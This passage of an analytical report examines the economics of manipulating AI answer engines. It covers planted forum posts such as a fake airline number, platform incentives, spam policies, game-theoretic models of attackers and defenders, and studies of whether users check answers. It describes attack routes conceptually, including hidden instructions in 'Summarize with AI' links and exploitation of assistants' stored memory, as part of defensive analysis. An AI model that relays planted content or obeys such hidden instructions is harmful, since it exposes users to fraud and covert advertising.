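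The fee goes to Reddit, but volunteers do much of the moderating. If the fee is flat, Reddit earns nothing extra from it when someone deletes a planted post. A fee that depended on how much planted material got through would give Reddit a reason to help the moderators, but somebody would have to measure how much got through, and subtle posts are hard to recognise.

Reddit has its own reason to keep spam off the site, because advertisers pay to reach readers and spam drives readers away. But some advertisers are interested in Reddit because AI assistants read it. Social Media Today reports that they hope to get their products recommended in AI search results. Reddit also sells tools that draw on its more than 22 billion posts and comments to help marketers place advertisements, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). So Reddit profits from companies'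 wish to be mentioned, as long as those companies don't ruin the discussions.

Answer platforms rely on sites such as Reddit to keep their discussions honest, but may be weakening the sites' motive to do so. If people read Reddit's discussions only in an assistant's summary, they see none of Reddit's advertisements, and Reddit loses part of its reason to keep those discussions honest. A licensing fee can replace the lost income without restoring that motive.

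### Google's spam rules

A platform can also threaten sites instead of paying them. On 15 May 2026, Google's *Latest documentation updates* clarified that the company's spam policies also apply to AI-generated responses in its search engine. Google now counts attempts to manipulate these responses as spam, and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that the change added no new rules.

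Google's rules cover much of what manipulators do. Google prohibits sites that pretend to offer a company's customer support or give false contact details for it. In separate guidance, Google warns that creating pages for every variation of a question, mainly to manipulate AI responses, breaks its rules on mass-produced content.

The Corvane post, though, appeared on a legitimate forum. Google lists spammy forum posts as user-generated spam and acknowledges that site owners are often unaware of them. Because the penalty falls on the site, the forum could lose visitors while the fraudster opens an account elsewhere. That gives forums a reason to moderate, and it gives the platform that cites a post some influence over the company that runs the forum. It also shifts the work of protecting Google's answers onto the forums.

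The threat probably works best against small sites. Few users would notice if Google dropped an obscure travel forum, but it would lose a large source of first-hand advice if it dropped Reddit. But small forums also have the least money for moderators, and some may respond to the threat by closing their comment sections.

### Does one platform's filter protect its rivals?

Platforms that read the same pages share some of their protection. All three agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments used Google's search results, so any spam Google removed would have disappeared for all of them. Of the 54 user-generated pages that recurred in Co-STORM's searches, 37 also recurred in STORM's. One planted comment can therefore reach several products, and deleting it protects them all.

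A private filter has less predictable effects. Suppose two platforms each let through 5% of planted posts, and a manipulator has time to write 100 posts. Platform A then improves its filter and lets through only 2.5%. The table shows how many posts succeed before and after the change.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts reach both platforms; the manipulator carries on | 5 → 2.5 | 5 → 5 | 10 → 7.5 |
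| Posts reach both platforms; the manipulator gives up | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Each post reaches one platform; the manipulator moves to B | 2.5 → 0 | 2.5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |

If platform A's filter makes a manipulator give up, platform B can free-ride on it, and A has too little reason to invest. If the manipulator moves to B instead, A's users are protected at the expense of B's. Security economists call the extreme case, where only the least protected party is harmed, the weakest-target rule. Under this rule, platforms may spend too much, because each tries to be a little safer than the next without making users as a whole any safer.

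Which row applies depends on the route. A post on a popular forum reaches many assistants with no extra work, so the manipulator doesn't have to choose between them. A "Summarize with AI" button opens one particular assistant, but the button's owner can easily link it to a different one. Assistants also use different sources. According to a report by the public-relations software company Muck Rack, described by Axios, Claude draws more on academic, government and technical sources and ChatGPT on mainstream news, while Gemini also regularly cites Wikipedia, Quora and YouTube. A manipulator trying to influence all three may have to write for each separately. Nobody seems to have measured whether manipulators switch assistants when one improves its filter.

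### When sellers hold back

Manipulators also react to one another. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products and varied how many of the sellers' web pages contained manipulative text. Each seller had a reason to add such text, but the more sellers did, the worse the products fared as a group.

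Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, asks when sellers in this position would refrain from attacking. Two sellers share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the attacker takes the whole market. If both attack and both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to β because users trust the answers less. Each seller refrains from attacking until the other attacks, and then both attack in every later period.

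Restraint lasts only if the sellers care enough about the future. If a dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars today, they hold back when

δ ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − β)*p*²).

A better filter, which lowers *p*, can make restraint less likely. The table uses δ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and *c* = 0.05.

| Attacks that succeed | Gain from attacking first | Later losses, at today's value | Better choice |
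|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.36 | Hold back |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.19 | Attack |
| 35% | 0.125 | 0.13 | Hold back |

When attacks nearly always work, a fight would ruin the market for both sellers, which gives them a reason to hold back. A filter that cuts the success rate to 50% makes the fight less destructive, but a seller can still gain a good deal by starting it. If the sellers can choose how strong an attack to make, they do best with a success rate of about 56%, so a filter that caps the rate at 70% changes nothing. The cap would have to be below about 38% for the sellers to hold back again.

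Making attacks more expensive works better. In this example, raising the cost from 0.05 to 0.06 makes holding back the better choice at every success rate. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a forum's barriers to newcomers did more than careful reading of their posts. But the effect disappears if weak attacks cost almost nothing, and the $14 purchase by Liu and colleagues suggests that some do.

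The two sellers in Hu's model can see whether the other has attacked, but real sellers see only rankings and citations, which makes restraint harder to maintain. The model's sellers also have a future in the market to protect. Two hotels in the same town might fit this description, but the Corvane fraudster has no market share to lose and no reason to hold back. The model also has only one search engine, so it can't show whether a better filter sends sellers to a rival search engine.

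### What a platform stands to lose

Reputation, business customers and competition all give a platform reasons to protect its answers, whatever the others do. When a traveller calls a false number from one of Google's summaries, newspapers name Google, and hardly anyone remembers the forum the number came from. A company that builds an assistant into its customer service has its own reputation at stake, so it may test several products and demand guarantees before signing. Tsoy's result about competing firms suggests that competition can strengthen these motives considerably.

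The platforms' behaviour is at least consistent with this. OpenAI's research agent hardly ever cited user-generated pages, while about one in eight of the citations from Google's agent were to such pages. That difference would be odd if every platform left the choice of sources to its search engine. But OpenAI may have had other reasons for rarely citing these pages, such as licensing deals or a preference for certain kinds of writing.

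Competition on reliability works only if customers can tell which product is more reliable, and they can judge this much more easily for fraud than for hidden advertising. Under Choi's rule, a platform could therefore spend heavily on preventing fraud and nothing on preventing hidden advertising.

Competition also discourages platforms from sharing what they know. A platform that discovers a network of planted posts can block it quietly and give better answers than its rivals, or it can report the posts to the forum and improve every platform's answers. Reporting takes little effort, but the platform loses its advantage over its rivals.

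## How much can users do for themselves?

A user worried about manipulated answers can check an answer against another source, report a bad one, or rely less on AI when a mistake would be serious. As in the Corvane case, checking mainly protects the user, while reporting mainly protects other people. Relying less on AI is a form of self-insurance because it limits the harm a planted answer can do.

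The Corvane passenger could, for example, ask assistants only for things like sightseeing tips, and never for anything that involves his card details. He would then lose some convenience on every trip, including those on which the assistant would have been right.

### Protect or insure?

In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang analyse how people divide their spending between protection and self-insurance. Each of *N* players faces an attack with probability *p*, and a successful attack costs the player *L*. Player *i* chooses how much to protect (*e*ᵢ) and how much to insure (*s*ᵢ), both on a scale from 0 to 1. Full protection costs *b* and full insurance costs *c*. A player who starts with *M* can expect to end up with

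*M* − *pL*(1 − *s*ᵢ)(1 − *H*) − *be*ᵢ − *cs*ᵢ.

*H* is the protection the whole group shares. Under total effort it is the average of everyone's effort, and under weakest link it is the smallest effort any player makes. A player's insurance reduces only that player's loss.

Total effort here is an average rather than the sum Varian uses, so each person's effort counts for less as the group grows. An average suits user reports of bad answers if the platform responds to the share of users who complain, because one complaint among a million barely changes that share.

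Suppose that *pL*, the expected loss without any precautions, is 20, that protection costs 5 and that insurance costs 19. In a group of three, a player who protects fully raises average protection by a third, which saves her 6.67 for a cost of 5. Even if the other two did nothing, her total cost would be 5 + 13.33 = 18.33, which is still less than the cost of insurance. So all three protect, and each pays 5.

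In a group of ten, the same effort still costs a user 5 but saves her only 2. So nobody protects, and everybody pays 19 for insurance against an expected loss of 20. A planner deciding for all ten would have each of them protect, which would remove the danger for a total of 50, compared with the 190 they spend on insurance.

Fully insured players also lose nothing in an attack, so they have no reason to protect anyone else. Likewise, a user who has stopped asking assistants for phone numbers will not see the false ones and so will not report them.

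The weakest-link model fits users who share an assistant. A company's staff might use one with a shared memory, where a single employee who clicks on a manipulative "Summarize with AI" button affects everybody's answers. Suppose that insurance now costs 12 and the other numbers stay the same. If the lowest effort in the group is *e*, a player who matches it faces an expected loss of 20(1 − *e*) and pays 5*e* for protection, or 20 − 15*e* in total. That total is 5 if everybody protects fully, but 12.5 if the most careless player makes half the full effort. Insurance costs less whenever *e* is below 8/15, or about 0.53, and everyone then gives up protecting. Cheaper insurance makes cooperation more fragile, because at a price of 6 the group would give up whenever the lowest effort was below about 0.93.

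Grossklags and colleagues expect large groups to fall below such a threshold, much as effort collapsed in the minimum-effort experiments. If each player has a 5% chance of making no effort, the chance that at least one makes none is 14% in a group of three and 99% in a group of a hundred. Suppose a player expects each colleague to make no effort with a 5% chance and full effort otherwise. If insurance costs 12, she is better off insuring once she has nine or more colleagues.

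These players are identical and choose simultaneously. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) lets players' costs and losses differ. Both papers also analyse the weakest-target rule.

Checking an answer for oneself is simpler, because it works whatever other people do. The user is like someone playing the game alone, who with these numbers would pay 5 to avoid an expected loss of 20. If checking takes little effort and manipulation is a serious danger, users can be expected to check without encouragement.

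### Few users open the sources

Users rarely click on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

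Google may show summaries mainly for simple questions that need no further reading. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the differences remained after they accounted for the question's length and form and for each person's habits. The 1% still understates how often people check, because it covers only the first three cited links and leaves out users who type in the airline's web address.

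A randomized experiment provides firmer evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension hid Google's AI summaries without leaving a gap on the page. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with the summary and 54% without it. In a ProMarket article, they give a slightly larger effect, a 39.8% drop in clicks.

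More than 95% of the participants in these two groups noticed no change in Google's pages or weren't sure, and both groups were equally satisfied with their searches. Visiting another website gives users a chance to see something that contradicts the answer, even if they don't go there to check it. The summaries reduced these visits by more than a third, but users didn't seem to feel any less well informed.

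People report clicking on sources more often than Pew observed. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers to their searches said they always or often clicked the links. If that third clicked only half the time and nobody else ever did, users would still open a source for about 17% of answers. The survey covered several countries, while Pew studied only Google users in the United States, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

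Other surveys have the same weakness. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey for a publishers' trade body in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one link to a media site. In the same survey, almost 40% of daily users of AI Mode, Google's conversational search, finished their search there, compared with about a quarter of those who used it once a month. Habit may make people less careful, or people who are satisfied with the answers may use AI Mode more.

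Some users do click through because they have doubts. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers 27 countries and territories, reports that people who click through from chatbots to news sites were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news.

Opening the cited source may not help the user. The source cited for Corvane's number is the forum post, which contains the same false number. This limits what can be learned from research on hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce without anyone manipulating them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews such research and finds that citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. A link can expose a hallucination if the page doesn't support the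 answer, but a page planted to mislead the AI does support it.

Links can also mislead users who never open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. To catch a planted phone number, a user has to check it against a source the manipulator doesn't control.

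### Can users tell when an answer is false?

Users might not need to check answers if they could recognize bad ones, or at least learn which assistants to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this with psychology students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). The students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot told to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot was right in the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how many students changed their minds in that last conversation.

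| | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, learned the correct answer each time | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right, learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The first row comes from an experiment with 123 students, the second from one with 128, and the last two from one with 420. All three also included conditions that the table leaves out. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students became more careful, but most of the unsure ones still followed a chatbot that had misled them four times.

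The students' task was hard because they weren't allowed to look anything up, and they did no better than guessing on the initial questions. The chatbot was also trying to persuade them, whereas an assistant that repeats a planted post only passes it on. In the largest experiment, some students received a one-line message with the supposedly correct answer instead of a conversation, which is closer to how a phone number appears in a summary. Without feedback, this message still led 16–19% of them to abandon a correct answer that they had been, on average, 95% sure of.

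Knowing something about the subject did help. In the first conversation, students who disagreed with the chatbot on a topic they felt confident about came to agree with it 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong.

Outside the laboratory, fraud victims find out they were misled, but people who follow a biased hotel recommendation rarely do. A user's experience with an assistant therefore probably teaches him very little about whether to trust it for recommendations like these.

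Having other sources within reach is not enough either. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six questions with the help of a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could consult any website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question, while others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer they were given. People who asked a second AI tended to be more accurate, but people who searched the web did not. A second AI is a good check on errors peculiar to the first, but its answer may well draw on the same planted post.

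*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) studied people who had the original video in front of them. Up to 51.3% of participants accepted false but plausible answers about the video without checking it. Their confidence averaged 4.5 out of 5 and hardly varied between conditions.

### Warnings and training

The easiest safeguard to add, a small-print warning that the assistant can make mistakes, doesn't seem to make users much more careful. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, this standard warning did not change how readily medical students took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general, but didn't reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they had read.

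A warning about motives has worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to chatbots instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short text explaining that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The text reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly affect their general trust in AI. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take added no measurable protection.

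This is encouraging, but the warning was true for everyone who read it. On a real platform, most answers don't serve a manipulator, so a useful warning would have to make people resist the planted ones without making them reject good advice. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future research. Also, a reader can discount a one-sided political argument just by being on guard, but a passenger who is on guard still doesn't know which phone number is Corvane's.

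The timing of a warning may also matter. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with about 150 people, advance warnings did not make participants more aware of a chatbot's manipulative tactics. One version of a warning shown at the moment of manipulation made participants comply less often, although they reported no greater awareness than the others. But to give such a warning, the software has to recognize the manipulation, and a platform that can recognize a planted post could leave it out of the answer.

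Training can make people feel more competent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of a model being trained. These 141 people rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. The self-ratings don't show that they catch more false answers.

Explanations meant to help users check AI answers can also lead them to accept wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several tools for verifying AI answers, including the source document, selected passages and an explanation written by a language model. People accepted answers more often when they had the explanation. Blanchard and colleagues similarly report that explanations increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They see more promise in telling users where a system tends to fail, which in one study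 helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

### Is checking worth the time?

Perhaps users who ignore advice to check are making a sensible choice. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument about computer security in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Experts tell people to inspect web addresses, choose complicated passwords and heed warnings about security certificates. Following this advice takes everyone some effort every day, but only a few people would ever have become victims. Herley argued that the experts treat users' time as if it had no value. He calculated that if users spent even one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times all the losses it causes.

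The argument applies at least as well to advice that users check AI answers. Yazan and colleagues cite research showing that 88% of statements in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Checking them all would take so much work that users might as well not use an assistant.

But Herley's calculation is about advice that applies to everything, and a user can choose what to check. In the next table, the user's time is worth $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute, and the other numbers are invented.

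| Question | Chance that the answer is planted | Loss if it is | Expected loss | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where should I eat tonight? | 1 in 100 | $20 | $0.20 | $1.25 (5 minutes of reading reviews) |
| What is the airline's phone number? | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.50 | $0.25 (1 minute on its website) |
| Where should I put my savings? | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $20 | $15 (an hour of research) |

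Checking the restaurant recommendation isn't worthwhile, even though it is the most likely to be planted. Looking up the airline's number is worthwhile if the check catches more than half of false numbers, and looking at the official website should catch nearly all of them. The case for researching the savings recommendation is weaker than it seems, because the hour of research is worthwhile only if it exposes at least three-quarters of planted recommendations. It may not, because many of the pages the user reads may come from the same campaign. Self-insurance could be better here, for instance putting only a small part of the savings into anything an assistant recommends.

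These results depend on probabilities that nobody knows, least of all the user. If only one airline number in 10,000 is false, the expected loss is 5 cents and the minute spent checking is wasted. But expected losses understate the case for checking when a loss would be ruinous, since losing $20,000 at once hurts most people far more than spending $20 a thousand times. Checks can also take much longer than planned, as happened to the traveller who got stuck in her airline's chat queue.

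Good advice would therefore be narrow. An example is "Never call a number from an AI answer before you have seen it on the company's own website." Users can learn this rule in a few seconds and need it perhaps a few times a year. It also identifies a specific danger, unlike a notice that the assistant can make mistakes.

Even narrow advice makes many people repeat the same work. If a million users see the same phone number and each spends a minute checking it, the time they spend is worth $250,000 at $15 an hour. The platform would need to check the number only once, which is an argument for automatic protections wherever many users ask the same question.

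## Do attackers go after the least sophisticated users?

Under the weakest-target rule, the attacker strikes only the least protected player, and anyone slightly more careful escapes. One careless user therefore shields everybody else, whereas under the weakest-link rule he endangers them. Grossklags and colleagues added the weakest-target game to the older ones to describe attackers who want as many victims as possible for as little effort as possible. Someone hijacking home computers to send spam, for example, has no reason to bother with the well-defended ones.

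Whether people who manipulate AI answers go after careless users depends largely on whether they can identify those users and reach them without spending resources on reaching everyone else.

### Staying ahead of the neighbours

Suppose an attack on the weakest user always succeeds, and ten users all make an effort of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tie for weakest, so the attacker hits all of them. Each would rather make an effort of 0.31 and escape, but the others reason the same way, so effort creeps upwards. Eventually protection costs more than self-insurance, and one user stops protecting and insures instead. The others then need only a little protection to stay ahead of him, so they cut back, and effort starts to rise again.

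Grossklags and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in which every player sticks to one choice. It does have one in which players choose at random. Say the expected loss is 20, full protection costs 15 and full insurance costs 12. In a group of ten, each player then insures with a probability of 5.5% and otherwise picks an effort between 0 and 0.8. In a pair, each would insure 40% of the time, because it is much harder to count on somebody else being weaker when there is only one other player. Counting both effort and losses, each player can expect to be 12 worse off, the same as if they had simply bought full insurance.

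The outcome is better if full protection can stop the attack and costs no more than insurance. In that case, the only equilibrium with fixed choices is the one where everybody protects fully. If protection costs 5, each of the ten pays 5 and the attacker gets nothing.

Grossklags and colleagues show in their follow-up paper that this equilibrium is fragile when people differ. It collapses if even one player's protection costs more than insurance. That player stops protecting, the others see that they can now get by with very little protection, and the race resumes. Among users of AI answers, this player could be someone who can't read the language of the airline's official website, so a check that takes most people a minute takes him an hour.

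### The decoy

To minimize the group's total cost, a planner would leave one player unprotected as a decoy and have the others make just enough effort to stay ahead. If insurance costs less than the expected loss, the planner would insure the decoy. In the examples above, the group of ten would pay about 12 in total, compared with 120 when players choose at random and 50 when everybody protects. Protecting everybody is cheaper only if it costs less in total than insuring one person. At 5 per person for protection and 12 for insurance, this is true only for a group of two.

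Grossklags and colleagues call the decoy a "sacrificial lamb" and point out that he is worse off than the others unless compensated. They would prefer a honeypot, a computer that exists only to attract attackers. Without one, they wonder whether somebody might volunteer out of altruism or deference.

The players in the model all have the same amount to lose, so the total loss is the same whichever of them the planner exposes. The choice would matter among real people, who have different amounts to lose. A planner who counted only dollars would expose whoever had the least money, because a fraudster can take only $400 from a person with $400 in the bank and far more from a rich one. But the person who loses that $400 may be unable to pay the rent, so a planner who counted hardship would expose the rich person instead, or nobody. The calculation also assumes that the decoy can insure himself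 cheaply, but the people most exposed to bad advice may have nothing to fall back on.

If manipulators do seek out the weakest users, those users act as decoys and everyone else benefits, even if nobody planned it. The developer in the weakest-link example had a selfish reason to help users take more care, but better-protected users have no such reason here. Helping the weakest might even remove their decoy, so the motive to help would have to come from sympathy or regulation.

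### When the attacker can't choose

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why most internet users neglect basic security yet seem to come to no harm in a given year. They argue that a large-scale attacker has to make a profit on average across everyone he attacks, including the people on whom the attack fails.

Their best-known example is a bank customer who uses her dog's name as a password. A fraudster who knew this could get into her account, but he would first have to find her. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, that a program can find the name online for 1% of those, and that it can also find the username for 1% of that smaller group. The fraudster then gets into one account for every million customers he investigates, so the customer is probably safe despite her terrible password.

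The same reasoning gives a break-even point for a manipulated answer. A hypothetical campaign that costs $2,000, reaches 100,000 readers and earns $50 per victim makes a profit only if it fools more than 40 readers, or 0.04% of them.

Suppose the campaign fools 50 people, 30 from a small group of careless readers and 20 from everybody else. It earns $2,500, a profit of $500. If the others become more careful, so that only 8 of them fall for it, the campaign earns $1,900 and loses $100. A fraudster who expects this won't run it, and the 30 careless readers are safe without having changed anything. His profit depends on how careful readers are on average, so he faces something close to a total-effort defence, in which careless readers free ride on the care that others take.

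This protection has two weaknesses. The fraudster may not know the success rate until he has tried, in which case 38 people lose money before he gives up. A cheaper campaign also needs fewer victims to break even. Liu and colleagues paid $14 for their planted posts. If such a purchase reached 100,000 readers, fooling one of them would make it profitable, however careful the other 99,999 were.

A fraudster has other costs, though. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that costs are the main limit on cybercrime when all of them are counted, including those of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Someone has to answer the false Corvane number, talk each caller into giving his card details and get the money out before the bank reverses the payment. A hotel that wants a flattering mention has none of these expenses. Careful users are therefore more likely to protect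 careless ones from fraud than from hidden advertising.

### Why mention Nigeria?

Scammers who send emails promising a share of a fortune are in a similar position. They can send the first message for almost nothing, but they spend hours corresponding with everyone who replies. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley found that 51% of the scam emails in an online collection named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. The senders invent dead generals and secret deposit boxes, so they could easily name a country that fewer people associate with fraud.

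Herley argues that an absurd story saves the scammer work. Sceptical people delete the message at once, and the few who reply are credulous enough that they might send money. A more plausible story would bring in more victims, but also many people who would see through it after the scammer had spent several days on them.

The next table uses invented numbers, with each victim paying $1,500.

| | Replies | People who pay | Profit if each reply costs $20 | Profit if each reply costs 20 cents |
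|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible story | 1,000 | 10 | −$5,000 | $14,800 |
| Implausible story | 50 | 6 | $8,000 | $8,990 |

At $20 per reply, the scammer does better with the story that loses him four of his ten victims. In Herley's notation, it is profitable to pursue everybody who replies only if the share of them who will pay exceeds

*C*/(*G* + *C*),

where *C* is the cost of pursuing someone and *G* is the net gain from someone who pays. Here the threshold is 1.3%. Only 1% of the people who answer the plausible story pay, compared with 12% of those who answer the implausible one.

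The result looks like the weakest-target game, because the scammer ends up with the most credulous people. He doesn't need to know who they are in advance, since they identify themselves by replying. But Herley notes an important difference from Grossklags and colleagues' game. If there are too few credulous people to make the scam profitable, even the most credulous escape.

When potential victims become rarer, the number of actual victims can fall even faster. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack brings in nine times what a failed one costs, and the attacker can tell potential victims from other people fairly well. If 10% of the population are potential victims, he does best by attacking 82% of them. If only 1% are, he does best by attacking only the clearest cases, which are 34% of them. A 10-fold drop in potential victims thus produces a 24-fold drop in actual victims. Splitting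 the remaining potential victims into twenty equal groups, each vulnerable to a different trick, would reduce the share he attacks from 34% to about 2%. So if different assistants are vulnerable to different planted posts, that variety may protect their users as a group, unless writing for another assistant costs almost nothing.

Fake victims help for the same reason. Some volunteers already draw scammers into long, pointless correspondence for fun, and Herley suggests that adding plausible but worthless targets could make some attacks unprofitable. An answer platform that discovered a planted phone number could use software as a decoy, calling the number and keeping the fraudsters talking without hurting anyone.

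### When replies become cheap

Herley published his explanation in 2012, when a person had to write every reply. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue that language models remove this limit. One scammer with a laptop can hold hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, in any language, so he no longer has to drive away everyone who might waste his time. Schneier and Raghavan expect scammers to switch to subtler stories, which work on many more people.

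In the last column of the table, where a reply costs 20 cents, the plausible story brings in $14,800 and the implausible one $8,990, so the scammer now wants all ten victims, including the four whom the implausible story would have put off. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, software engineer Manish Goregaokar similarly warns that people who were too smart for the old scams can no longer count on being safe. On this view, AI gives fraudsters less reason to leave more sophisticated people alone, rather than making them concentrate on the least sophisticated.

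There is some evidence that chatbots can do the work of gaining a victim's trust. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which 22 people, who didn't know its purpose, exchanged messages with chatbots and human "scammers" for a week. By some measures, the chatbots gained the participants' trust better than the humans did. The group was small, and gaining trust is only the first part of such a scam, though in real cases it is usually the longest. If fraudsters automate this part, decoys also become less useful, because keeping a chatbot talking to a fake victim costs very little.

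### Choosing readers through an AI answer

Someone who plants a phone number for Corvane in a forum can't choose who will ask an assistant for it. Sophisticated and unsophisticated users may well get the same answer. In this kind of attack, the manipulator faces all users together, as Florêncio and Herley describe.

But the attacker can choose the topic, which partly determines who the readers are, without knowing anything about them individually. A false airline number reaches people whose flight has just been cancelled. They may be highly educated, but being in a hurry is enough to make them vulnerable. Praise for an unapproved supplement, which Zhang and colleagues planted successfully in their simulation, reaches people who are already willing to try such things. Posts about quick loans reach people who need money this week.

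Attackers can also select victims by language. A fraudster could post a false phone number for an immigration office in a language that few websites use. His post would have little genuine material to compete with, and its readers would mostly be immigrants, many of whom couldn't easily check the answer against an official page in English. He can also target the assistant that filters its sources least well or whose users suit him best.

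Going after particular people is harder. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, another paper by Herley, distinguishes attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each person. An attacker who has to work on each person reaches far fewer people, so he has to earn more from each. He needs targets who are visibly and unusually valuable, so he ignores nearly everybody. By this reasoning, a manipulator who tailors a trick to one person's stored memory should prefer a company's head of purchasing to a poor pensioner, even if the pensioner would be easier to fool.

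Easy victims are also hard to recognise when they are rare. Suppose that when 1% of people are potential victims, 90% of those who show certain signs are potential victims. If only 1 person in 100,000 is a potential victim, the same signs will pick out a potential victim less than 1% of the time. The attacker also needs many past victims to learn what the signs are, as Herley points out in both papers on finding victims.

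Personalised assistants could find vulnerable users for a manipulator. An assistant that remembers that its user is in debt may add this to a search, or give more weight to pages written for people in debt. The manipulator only has to publish a page about loans for people whom banks have turned down, and the assistant matches it to the right readers without him learning who they are. He could also hide a request in a "Summarize with AI" link, telling the assistant to recommend a lender whenever the user mentions money trouble. These are inferences from how such products work, not reports of actual campaigns.

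If the $2,000 campaign in the break-even example fools only 30 of its 100,000 readers, it loses $500 and nobody runs it. But if 24 of those 30 are among the 5,000 readers with serious debts, and a page aimed at them costs $400, the narrower campaign earns $1,200, a profit of $800. The caution of the other 95,000 readers then protects only themselves. The more precisely attackers can pick their targets, the closer users come to the weakest-target game, and AI makes it cheaper to write a separate page for each group.

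### Who relies on AI answers?

The best recent figures are about health. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of American adults polled in early 2026 said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. About one in five of these users gave the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason, and younger and poorer users were more likely to give this reason. PBS mentions other reasons, such as having no time for an appointment or having felt dismissed by a doctor. In a later KFF poll, 29% of adults said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month.

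Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that, in the first poll, 40% of people without health insurance had asked an AI about their health, compared with 31% of those with insurance. The rate was 36% among adults under 30. These gaps are modest, and doctors and other professionals remained the most common source, used by 80% of all adults. But a person who asks a chatbot because he can't afford a doctor has no doctor to catch a bad answer, so the same planted advice may do him more harm.

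People who have no alternative may follow an AI's advice even if they only half believe it. PBS reports that only about a third of people who had recently used AI for health information told Gallup they trusted its accuracy.

### Who believes false answers?

Education seems to make people somewhat harder to mislead. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested how people respond when an AI gives a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation. People with less formal education were more likely to accept the answer, and those with graduate degrees were least likely to accept it. People who already had strong faith in AI were also easier to mislead. Older participants were more sceptical than younger ones, contrary to the common view that elderly people are the easiest to deceive.

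Yazan and colleagues found a similar effect of trust. When their chatbot was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the correct answer, while those who knew more about how chatbots work did better. When the chatbot was right, trust helped. So trusting an assistant can be sensible if it is nearly always right, but that trust hurts users when they meet a planted answer.

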